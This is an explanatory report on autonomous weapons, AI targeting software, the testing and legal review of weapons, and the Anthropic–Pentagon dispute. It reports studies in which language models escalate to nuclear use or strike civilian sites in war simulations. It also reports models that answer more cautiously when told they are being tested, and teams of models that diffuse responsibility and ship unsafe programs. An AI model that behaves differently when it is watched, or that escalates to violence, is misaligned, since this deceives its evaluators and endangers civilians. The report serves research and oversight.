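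Designers can also set a fixed procedure for how machines interact, since coordination by free conversation often breaks down. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes a simulated game in which language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, controlled a team of defenders against a team of intruders. Intruders broke through less often when the defenders used an auction to settle conflicts over targets than when they acted independently or took orders from one central model. But an auction only assigns targets to machines and does not determine whether a target is an enemy. The game also contained birds and civilian drones, and in one run a defender chased a civilian drone until both were lost.

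### Software that assigns targets

Armed forces that operate thousands of drones add a separate layer of software that combines reports from many sensors into one map, keeps aircraft out of each other's way, and proposes or assigns a weapon for each target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes Ukraine's version, Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map. It now takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, microphones, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings to a chatbot. Ukraine flies about 400 types of drone, and a single strike by a small piloted drone can take three to six people, so commanders have a strong reason to automate the work. The closest American equivalent is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon designated a formal programme in March 2026.

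How software assigns drones to targets affects how many civilians die. Suppose one drone has a large warhead and another a small one, and there are two targets, one beside a market and one in a field. At the market, the large warhead would be expected to kill four civilians and the small one 0.5. If the software minimises flying time and the drone with the large warhead is nearer the market, it will send that drone there, saving a few minutes but increasing the expected deaths. The fault would lie in the assignment, since both drones would be attacking lawful targets under rules that had passed review.

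Bondar and Mande argue that software that picks a target and sends a drone to hit it without further action by an operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon, because it already meets the test in the Pentagon's directive. They would extend the definition to any agent that does this, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. They want the United States to build such software faster, but under the directive's reviews.

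A drone that attacks only the targets it is given looks semi-autonomous because it doesn't choose them. But if software supplied the target, no person chose it either, and a reviewer who examined only the drone would miss how the target was selected. Software that proposes targets may also need little change to assign them. Where a person has to approve each proposal, that requirement may be a single setting in the program, and changing it could quickly turn a planning aid into an autonomous weapon. It makes sense to review the software before anyone changes that setting.

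The paper's wording is too broad, though, when it covers any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", because that includes a program that schedules fuel deliveries. A narrower test would be whether the program's output names a target and reaches a weapon without a person deciding on it. The paper's case for urgency is also inconsistent. It states that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on board a drone, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

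### The school in Minab

Software at this level can also spread one wrong record through every later check. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and in its first days an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that about 120 children were killed. According to NOTUS, the strike was a mistake, and the school had been labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

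The cause is much less certain. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and it reportedly ran Claude, the American company Anthropic's language model. That doesn't establish that either program proposed or checked this target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the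 lawful use of any AI tool.

An outdated record can lead to an attack on a protected site even when the decision rule is sound. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but it became a school some years ago. The rule permits attacks on barracks, the list of protected sites has no school at that address, and the casualty estimate is low because few civilians live in barracks. An officer then reads the same label and approves the attack. None of these four checks can catch the error, because they all depend on the same record. A more capable language model that read only the database would make the same mistake.

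Records also go out of date at a rate that planners can estimate. If 1% of listed buildings change their use each year, a list of 1,000 five-year-old records would contain about 49 errors. A constraint could block attacks on any building that nobody has recently checked against new images, just as information that a bus is carrying troops should expire. If each check takes an analyst an hour, checking 1,000 buildings would take 125 analysts one eight-hour shift. That is a lot of staff, but probably feasible for a large armed force planning a war, and the law requires feasible precautions.

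A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but planners may have prepared many of them months earlier, so the speed of the campaign proves little by itself. AI could still have contributed without malfunctioning. If software lets a staff prepare ten times as many targets but the same number of people recheck them, each target gets a tenth of the attention. Only the Pentagon's records could show whether that happened here.

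### Language models in simulated conflicts

Most public evidence on how language models handle the use of force comes from simulations. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. The models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In another wargame that year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models acted more aggressively than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

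*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, adapted Rivera's method to test how language models choose targets. Each simulation had six countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Ten of these were strikes on civilian sites, such as hospitals, or on dual-use sites, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and the military. The study ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

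| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a strike on a civilian site | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Civilian sites struck per simulation | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Dual-use sites struck per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Expected deaths per such strike, turns 1–4 | 25 | 13 | 12 |
| Expected deaths per such strike, turns 10–14 | 37 | 22 | 23 |

The models avoided civilian sites. Six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and random choices would have produced 42 strikes on civilian sites, compared with one to four for the models. But any deliberate attack on a hospital that has kept its protection is unlawful, so even Gemini's record would be unacceptable in a weapon. The study gave each type of target a fixed number of expected deaths, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, so the rise in expected deaths means that the models chose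 deadlier types of target as the crisis went on, which a test with a single question would not have shown.

Simulations like this can show that a failure is possible and compare models under equal conditions. But they can't predict how often a model would fail on real missions in a war, because whoever writes the scenario decides how often situations that invite failure arise and what the alternatives are. In this simulation, half the actions on the list were strikes of some kind, which may have encouraged violence, and no human players took the same test. The models are also old, and versions adapted for military use may behave differently.

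Newer models do better but still sometimes break the law of war. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 136 episodes from real conflicts since 1945 into anonymous planning problems. Where a legal limit applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92% of situations and GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5%. Most breaches occurred because the model hadn't recognised that a limit applied. When Li and colleagues compressed the weakest model to save memory, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. This is a problem for machines without a radio link, which can't use a large model in a data centre and have to rely on a small one on board.

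Military lawyers wrote the marking scheme, but the three language models that applied it were also among the nine tested, so the scores need some caution. Refusals were also a poor sign of legal understanding. The commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, even though the violence was similar.

A model's output can also vary when the facts stay the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put every question to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The researchers caused part of this variation by shuffling the order of the options and leaving some randomness switched on. Even so, a reviewer who asks a model once learns little about what it will output the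 next time.

Changes in the setting matter even more. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one, so a reviewer who tested it only without a deadline would have judged it restrained. The crises also resembled the example of the drones on the ceasefire line. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and simulated accidents sometimes replaced a move with a harsher one without the other side being told. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

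Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had been the most influential factor for 17 models, but with the extra sentence, civilian victims became the most influential factor for 12 of them. Real tests are seldom labelled so plainly, but a reviewer should disguise some scenarios as ordinary work and compare the results.

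### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Military planning software may combine several language models, one to summarise intelligence, another to propose targets and a third to match weapons to them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of models can act less safely than one copy of the same model. In one of the study's tasks, all of which were civilian, the models had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It was impossible to do both, so the models had to choose what to sacrifice.

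Either a single model wrote the whole program, or one copy acted as manager and divided the work among eight others. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single model's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result on one task therefore didn't predict the result on another.

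Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who don't help because others are present. Models in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was much weaker for the news task. Having the models review each other's work or use a group chat didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one model that was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

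All the models were versions of Claude and none of the tasks involved force, so the figures don't measure error rates in targeting. The same mechanism is still plausible in targeting. For example, a component that checks targets against a list of protected sites can perform its assigned task correctly even if nobody has updated the list for years. For a weapon, the safety lead should probably be a person with the authority to stop the operation, since the law places the duty on people.

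### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who writes the rule

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over whether the maker of an AI model may limit the model's use in weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic prohibited two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It did so both in its contracts and through safeguards built into Claude, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

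Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop the limits, and it refused. On 3 March he designated its products a supply-chain risk, and the department later ordered their removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic's main argument about weapons is that the technology isn't reliable enough. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the company accepts that the Pentagon, not private firms, makes military decisions, but says some uses are beyond what current AI can do safely. The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise operations. According to the broadcaster DW, its spokesman also denied that it wanted to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the immediate disagreement was less about whether to build such weapons than about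 who makes the final decision on how the military uses AI.

Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one version as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), though the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon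 Label*). These cases concern the government's power over a supplier, so they won't settle which limits are wise.

The Pentagon's concern is more convincing for safeguards inside the model than for contract terms. Both sides can read a contract before an operation starts, but a learned refusal might appear mid-operation, and the uneven refusals in *WARBENCH* suggest that it might not follow the law. This is a reason to write constraints down and give the system a safe fallback, but not a reason to abandon constraints.

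The same tests support Anthropic's reliability argument, since even the best model missed the legal standard in 8% of cases. But the argument is about current models and would weaken as they improve. A company's limits are also a fragile protection, because the company can change them and the military can switch to a supplier that has none.

A weakness of "any lawful use" is that the department would set the numbers that the law of war leaves open, such as the threshold for identification, and could later relax them without asking anyone. Legislators could set limits that bind both the department and its suppliers. Liang reports that a Senate committee approved draft rules in June that would require operator supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Senate's text may not become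 law.

Anthropic's limit on weapons also applies only to fully autonomous ones. The Pentagon says that people make the decisions in its operations in general. If that was true of the strike on Minab, the limit would not have applied. A rule for software that recommends targets would have to cover how old its data is and how much time people have to check it.

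## Testing and approving the rule

Before an armed force uses an autonomous weapon, somebody has to show that the decision rule matches what people intended, that the machine follows the rule, and that it will keep doing so in places unlike the test range. A weapon can pass one of these checks and fail the others.

Suppose a constraint forbids attacks within 200 metres of a school, and the software measures from a single map coordinate for each school. One school's grounds are 300 metres across, with the coordinate at the centre, so a target 60 metres outside the fence is 210 metres from the coordinate, and the machine permits the attack. It has followed its rule, but the lawyer who asked for the constraint meant 200 metres from the edge of the grounds. Even if a programmer corrects the measurement, the machine may still attack beside a hotel basement where teachers have held lessons since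 shells hit the school, because no map lists the basement as a school.

Engineers use "validation" for checking that the rule matches what people meant, and "verification" for checking that the machine follows the rule. One way to start validating that takes little work is to write a few hundred scenes and have military lawyers mark each one "attack allowed" or "hold fire" without seeing the rule. Engineers then run the rule on the same scenes. If its answer differs from the lawyers' answer, one of them is wrong. When the lawyers disagree with each other, the specification has left a legal choice open, and someone with authority has to make it. The exercise finds only the mistakes that the scenes expose, so the people who wrote the rule shouldn't also write the scenes.

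### Proof, simulation, trials and service

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A model of the software never reaches a forbidden state | Whether the model matches the machine and the sensors report the truth |
| Simulation | How the software behaves in very many scenes, including dangerous ones | Whether real scenes differ in ways the simulator omits |
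| Field trials | How the whole machine performs with real sensors, weather and jamming | Rare failures, and scenes too dangerous to stage |
| Monitoring in service | How it performs on real missions against a real enemy | Anything before first use, and errors that nobody reports |

Proof works best for limits on area, time and the number of attacks. A model checker, a program that works through every possible order of events, would find the fault in the earlier example where three drones each saw that one attack was left and all fired. But nobody can prove that a classifier will recognise every bus, because that would require a definition of a bus in pixels, which doesn't exist.

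A simulator can run thousands of scenes overnight, but its smoke, crowds and enemy are designed by people and may not match real ones. Engineers can check it by staging some of the same scenes outdoors. If the simulator predicts one failure per 1,000 runs and the real machine fails six times in 300, the simulator is missing something, perhaps dust on the lens. If the machine doesn't fail at all, that is reassuring, but 300 trials are too few to confirm a failure rate as low as one in 1,000.

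Field trials use inert warheads, with actors or dummies in place of civilians. The Department of Defense directive requires testing against "adaptive adversaries", so the team playing the enemy has to be free to change its tactics between runs. If the team is limited to an agreed list of decoys, the trial measures only how well the machine handles those decoys.

Monitoring in service produces the most realistic data, but the failures it counts are real attacks that hit something they shouldn't have. Suppose a fleet makes 50 attacks a day and one in 10,000 fails this way, which is one every 200 days. An update then raises the rate to one in 1,000. Three failures within two months would be strong evidence of a change, because the old rate would produce that many less than 1% of the time.

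An armed force can collect some of this evidence before it allows the machine to fire. In shadow operation, the machine flies on ordinary missions and records each attack it would have made, while operators make the real decisions. This endangers nobody, but it measures how often the machine agrees with operators, who also make mistakes. It also doesn't show how the machine would behave after its first weapon exploded.

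### How many trials are enough

Twenty independent yes-or-no facts make 1,048,576 possible situations, which a simulator running ten scenes a second would finish in 29 hours. Thirty facts make over a billion, which would take 3.4 years. Even then, running each situation once would usually miss a failure that happens one time in 50.

Testers therefore sample, and statistics tells them how much a sample can support. If a machine fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than $p$, testers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

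$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives 29,956 trials. The last column of the table assumes a range can fly 24 trials a day.

| Claim: failures are rarer than | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed if one fails | Time for the clean series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 4 months |
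| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 34 years |

Good machines can also fail the test. A machine that fails on average once in 20,000 trials has half the failure rate the claim allows, yet it would complete 30,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Even a machine with a tenth of the allowed rate would fail at least once in about a quarter of such series. A sensible plan states beforehand how many more trials to run after a failure. Otherwise the team will be tempted to explain the failure away and not count it.

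The formula also assumes independent trials. If 30,000 runs consist of 300 scenes repeated 100 times each, and the scene largely determines whether the classifier errs, the runs provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which is enough to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 100.

The trials must also resemble the missions. Suppose a drone fails 5% of the time in fog and never otherwise. On a desert range without fog, it could complete 30,000 trials without a failure. That record would be accurate for the desert, but in a river valley in November, with fog on 40% of missions, the same drone would fail on one mission in 50.

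### Reducing the number of tests

Engineers have several ways to avoid testing a billion situations, and each replaces tests with an assumption that somebody should write down.

Mission limits are the simplest. If a commander can fix ten of the thirty facts before launch, for example by using the weapon only at sea, in daylight and away from shipping lanes, about a million situations remain. This assumes that the facts stay fixed. If a fishing boat strays into the area, the drone is in a situation that nobody tested.

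Engineers can also split the software into parts and test each part separately. If thirty facts divide into three groups of ten, and each group affects only one part, this takes 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 cases. The method assumes that the parts affect each other only through connections that the engineers have checked. That assumption may fail if a camera and a navigation program share a processor and one slows the other down.

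Another method assumes that most faults need only two or three facts to coincide. Eight well-chosen scenes can cover every combination of any two of thirty yes-or-no facts, and a few dozen can cover every combination of any three. But five facts have 32 combinations, so eight scenes can cover at most a quarter of them. If the machine fails only when the vehicle is white, parked, in shade, facing away and next to a person, the eight scenes will probably miss the fault.

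Testers can also concentrate on hard cases. Suppose that in one mission in 1,000, a person steps out from behind cover in the last three seconds. A series of 30,000 ordinary missions would include only about 30 such moments. If testers stage 3,000 of them without a failure, they can claim that the machine fails in fewer than one in 1,000. This hazard would then cause failures on fewer than one mission in a million. Staging the moments gives far stronger evidence about this hazard with a tenth as many trials. However, the estimate of how often the hazard occurs may come from a different war, and the list of hazards includes only those people thought of.

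### Components that change

All this evidence applies to only one version of the software. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that small changes to a model's training data can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret, and that testing a model can take longer than building the next one. A test range that flies 24 trials a day completes 168 between weekly updates, which can support a claimed failure rate of about one in 56.

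The directive requires appropriate testing of changes made to a system after its first operational tests, to confirm that they haven't degraded critical safety features. Some changes may require new trials of the whole system. But testers must also confirm that the software "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Both requirements make sense, the second because a fault that nobody can quickly correct is dangerous. Together, though, they oblige armed forces to build systems that can change faster than anyone can test them in the field.

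The usual compromise is a library of recorded scenes. Engineers run the old and new versions on, say, 100,000 recordings and have people examine the 200 on which they disagree. This is quick and often finds new faults, but the test becomes less reliable as the library is reused. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that each fail once in 1,000 scenes, and tests them on the same 3,000 scenes. Each has about a 5% chance of passing without a failure. If their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so, and the team will want to field that version. Reviewers need a separate set of scenes that the developers never see, and they have to replace it from time to time.

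If a component keeps learning after launch, testers never have a finished version to examine. Two hundred drones that learn separately on different fronts will soon have 200 different decision rules. An armed force can avoid this by collecting data in the field, retraining only at a base, and testing one new version for the whole fleet. Engineers could also let each drone adjust a few minor settings, such as camera exposure, within fixed bounds and test it at the extremes, though this assumes that it behaves no worse at the settings in between.

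Language models used in targeting may respond to signs that they are being tested, as the models in Chupilkin's experiment did, which can make test results misleading. Drone classifiers mostly don't have this problem. Suppose a model makes a serious error once in 10,000 decisions when it treats a situation as a test and once in 100 when it doesn't. If it treats 98% of trials but only 10% of real missions as tests, testers will measure about one serious error in 3,400 decisions, but the rate on real missions will be about one in 111. More trials of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't correct the difference.

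Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognize by replaying data from real missions in the format that the model receives in service, or by using shadow operation. But in a replay, the recorded enemy doesn't react to what the model does. Putting the most important constraints in a separate monitor is safer, because the monitor works the same way whether or not the model detects a test. Simple classifiers have a milder version of the problem. If every tank on the range has the same faded paint, a classifier may learn to recognize the paint instead of the tank.

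### The legal review of a new weapon

Test results matter only if someone can refuse approval because of them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never joined the treaty but, according to Wood and Hamilton, has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

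The legal review of a rifle is short. Lawyers check whether a treaty bans it, whether soldiers can aim it at a particular target and whether it causes needless suffering. They don't examine whom it will hit, because that depends on the soldier. With an autonomous weapon, the machine partly determines whom the weapon hits, so reviewers also need the target profile, the error rates and the conditions in which testers measured them.

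Reviewers will often find that the weapon is lawful in some circumstances but not others. For example, they might find that a drone that hunts radars is lawful over open desert, but that using it in a city would breach the duty to take precautions. That finding protects people in the city only if someone turns it into a mission limit and the limit reaches the commander who launches the drone.

Article 36 leaves the method to each state. It sets no standard of evidence and doesn't require a state to publish its findings or let outsiders check them. It also doesn't specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new, which matters a great deal for a classifier that engineers retrain every month. American policy is clearer on this point, because the directive requires legal reviews of modifications as well as purchases.

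### The senior review under Directive 3000.09

In the United States, senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before the weapons are fielded, or made available for operational use. A working group of officials and military officers from across the Defense Department advises them.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
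| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Displays, training and tactics have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
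| Law | A preliminary review is complete | The full review is complete |
| Later changes | Not covered | Monitoring is in place, and engineers can correct faults fast enough |

The early stage is useful because a design is still easy to change. If officials notice that a drone can't break off an attack, engineers can add a way to do so before building a thousand drones. But Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in a briefing covered by Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't cover laboratory work and early experiments. He also said that it bans no particular weapon. The directive sets out a procedure, and how strict that procedure is depends on the officials who apply it.

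The directive also contains no numbers. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", to a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. One under secretary is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Until such thresholds exist for a type of weapon, officials could comply with the directive by requiring 30,000 trials without a failure, and their successors could comply by requiring 300.

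The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review, although they still need testing and a legal review. These are semi-autonomous weapons, some supervised defences of bases and crewed vehicles, supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The exemption for bases and crewed vehicles covers only defence against sudden or massed attacks, but the exemption for uncrewed vehicles has no such condition. An armed drone that escorts other drones could therefore qualify for an exemption more easily than a gun that protects sailors.

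The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use. Just Security notes that the US military fields some weapons capable of acting autonomously as semi-autonomous, purely as a matter of policy. Commanders may not use such a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, but the barrier may be an order or a software setting. The UN expert group's text covers whatever a system "is capable of", so a drone that the US classes as semi-autonomous could count as autonomous under that text.

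An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Frequent small updates could add up to a substantial change without triggering a review. If each weekly update changes the machine's decision in 0.5% of recorded scenes, no single update would count as substantial, but a year of them could change its decision in up to 26% of the scenes. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the one officials approved, not with last week's.

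The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The department must still test the weapon and review its legality. But the directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and doesn't require the department to tell anyone outside about it.

Outsiders can't judge how well the process works, because so little of it is public. Before the 2023 revision, FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* quoted Horowitz as the source for the claim that no part of the department had triggered the full review in the decade since the directive was first issued. DefenseScoop (2023) found the Pentagon unwilling to discuss reviews under the new version, and Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make reviews transparent and limit waivers. There may have been no reviews before 2023 because nobody was building such weapons, or because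 the weapons being built were exempt.

### Whether the revised directive has appeared

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI in national security (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review of the directive every year after that.

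By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a revised directive, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The Pentagon could have finished a new version without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so part of the policy may never become public.

The memorandum is ambiguous about what a revision would change. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests shorter reviews. But it also demands "rigorous" testing and systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it ordered standard test methods for AI in national security within 120 days. It further requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's approval. Whatever its motive, this last requirement helps testers, because a supplier's unannounced update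 to a model could invalidate the test results.

The 2023 revision came more than ten years after the original, which is far too slow for this technology. An annual review avoids such long gaps, but a weapon can take longer than a year to develop, so its designers may have to meet standards that change between the two approvals.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former marine, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. They covered:

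- how the new text would prevent attacks on American troops by their own weapons;
- whether the department had assessed if adversaries want to exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its access to allies' territory;
- how it balances speed against the risk of such manipulation;
- which safeguards protect civilians in host countries;
- whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory;
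- who is responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm.

An enemy who learns that a hastily tested American drone mistakes a certain truck for a missile launcher can drive such a truck through an allied town, provoking a strike that could turn the residents against the Americans. Tests that treat failures as random would badly underestimate the danger of this manipulation, because the enemy would create the rare case on purpose.

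### What Congress has proposed

The directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put parts of the directive into law in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Liang, the draft would make the existing review process a legal requirement, add criteria for testing, and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI and autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Much of the wording came from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a related provision from Senator Mark Kelly, meant to keep people in authority over lethal force.

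The repository may be the most valuable of these provisions for engineers, because near misses are much more common than accidents. If a drone locks on to the wrong vehicle 20 times for each time it hits the wrong one, a fault that would take 200 days to cause an accident would cause a near miss in about ten. The repository helps only if units report near misses honestly, which they are more likely to do when a report doesn't end somebody's career.

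The draft's requirement that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it could be harder to apply. A strict reading would exclude a drone that flies beyond radio range, while a loose one might count a timer that ends the mission as a way to stop the weapon. Lawmakers should specify which reading they intend.

The Pentagon's test office, formally the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. In a memorandum of 28 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, saying that some of its work was redundant. He expected the cut to save about $300 million a year. Liang reports that the following year's budget request proposed to cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The military services run most tests themselves, so testing can continue, but the cuts leave fewer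 people outside the service that wants a weapon to examine its test plan.

The House passed its own defence bill in July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiators drew from both versions. The corresponding House document, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has sections on deputy directors for the test office, regional test hubs and an alternative testing pathway for some programmes. Negotiators can drop or rewrite a committee's provisions at this stage, so a reviewer should rely on the June draft only where the final law repeats it.

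### How fast to field

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also kills people. Hegseth made this view official policy for defences against drones in September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials must now treat delays in handling requests for these defences as operational risks. A new process is also supposed to cut one type of software approval from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing. The pressure for speed will probably grow. Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* plans for a new military command for autonomous and robotic systems, due to reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027.

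The argument is sound within limits. Suppose a new defence would save two soldiers a month, so 12 would die during six more months of testing. If there is a one-in-five chance that the tests would uncover a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people, testing would save six lives on average, and the delay would do more harm than good. If the chance is one in two, testing would save 15 on average, and the delay would be worth it. Officials rarely know this chance before they test. The calculation also treats soldiers whom the weapon protects and civilians whom it might hit as interchangeable, which the law doesn't allow a commander to do. Still, a reviewer who counts only the harm from approving a weapon too early overlooks the deaths that delay can cause.

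The example of defence against drones also gives only limited support to the case for speed, because the targets are machines and the directive already exempts many supervised defences of this kind from the senior review. The case is much weaker for a weapon that searches a town for vehicles.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for caution from experience. In 2009, Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement in one place. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, and the shots wounded two other Rangers. Ramos concludes that machines should help by pointing out contradictions, but that people should still decide whether to fire in close combat. The story doesn't prove this, since a person made the mistake. It is better evidence that several sources can agree and all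 be wrong, which testing each source separately would not reveal. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where testers can also come much closer to listing everything the machine will meet.

Others want a minimum level of human involvement that no approval can waive. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a law setting such a minimum for lethal decisions and argues that it would preserve military effectiveness. The minimum would help only if the people involved had time to think. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI.

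Some of the delay can be avoided without weakening standards. Wood and Hamilton propose that armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development. A lawyer who sees a design in its second month can object before engineers build ten versions with the same flaw. But firms would choose when to consult these advisers, so they could hide problems from them. Advisers also shouldn't approve weapons they helped shape. The proposal would reduce delays from paperwork and late redesigns, but the 30,000 trials would take as long as before.

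Approval in stages would save more time. Officials could approve a weapon for open sea after 3,000 clean trials, use shadow operation to collect evidence for coastal waters, and extend the approval only when that evidence is good enough. The directive already allows for this, because it requires a new review when the environment is substantially different. Officials are most likely to skip a stage in a war that is going badly, when a commander who needs the weapon in a port city asks the deputy secretary for a waiver before anyone has tested it there.

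## How much harder the task is expected to become

Staged approval works only if reviewers can keep up with the weapons they have to review. Many people predict that they won't, because writing and checking decision rules is getting harder. "Harder" can refer to at least five different changes, which don't always happen together.

### Measuring difficulty

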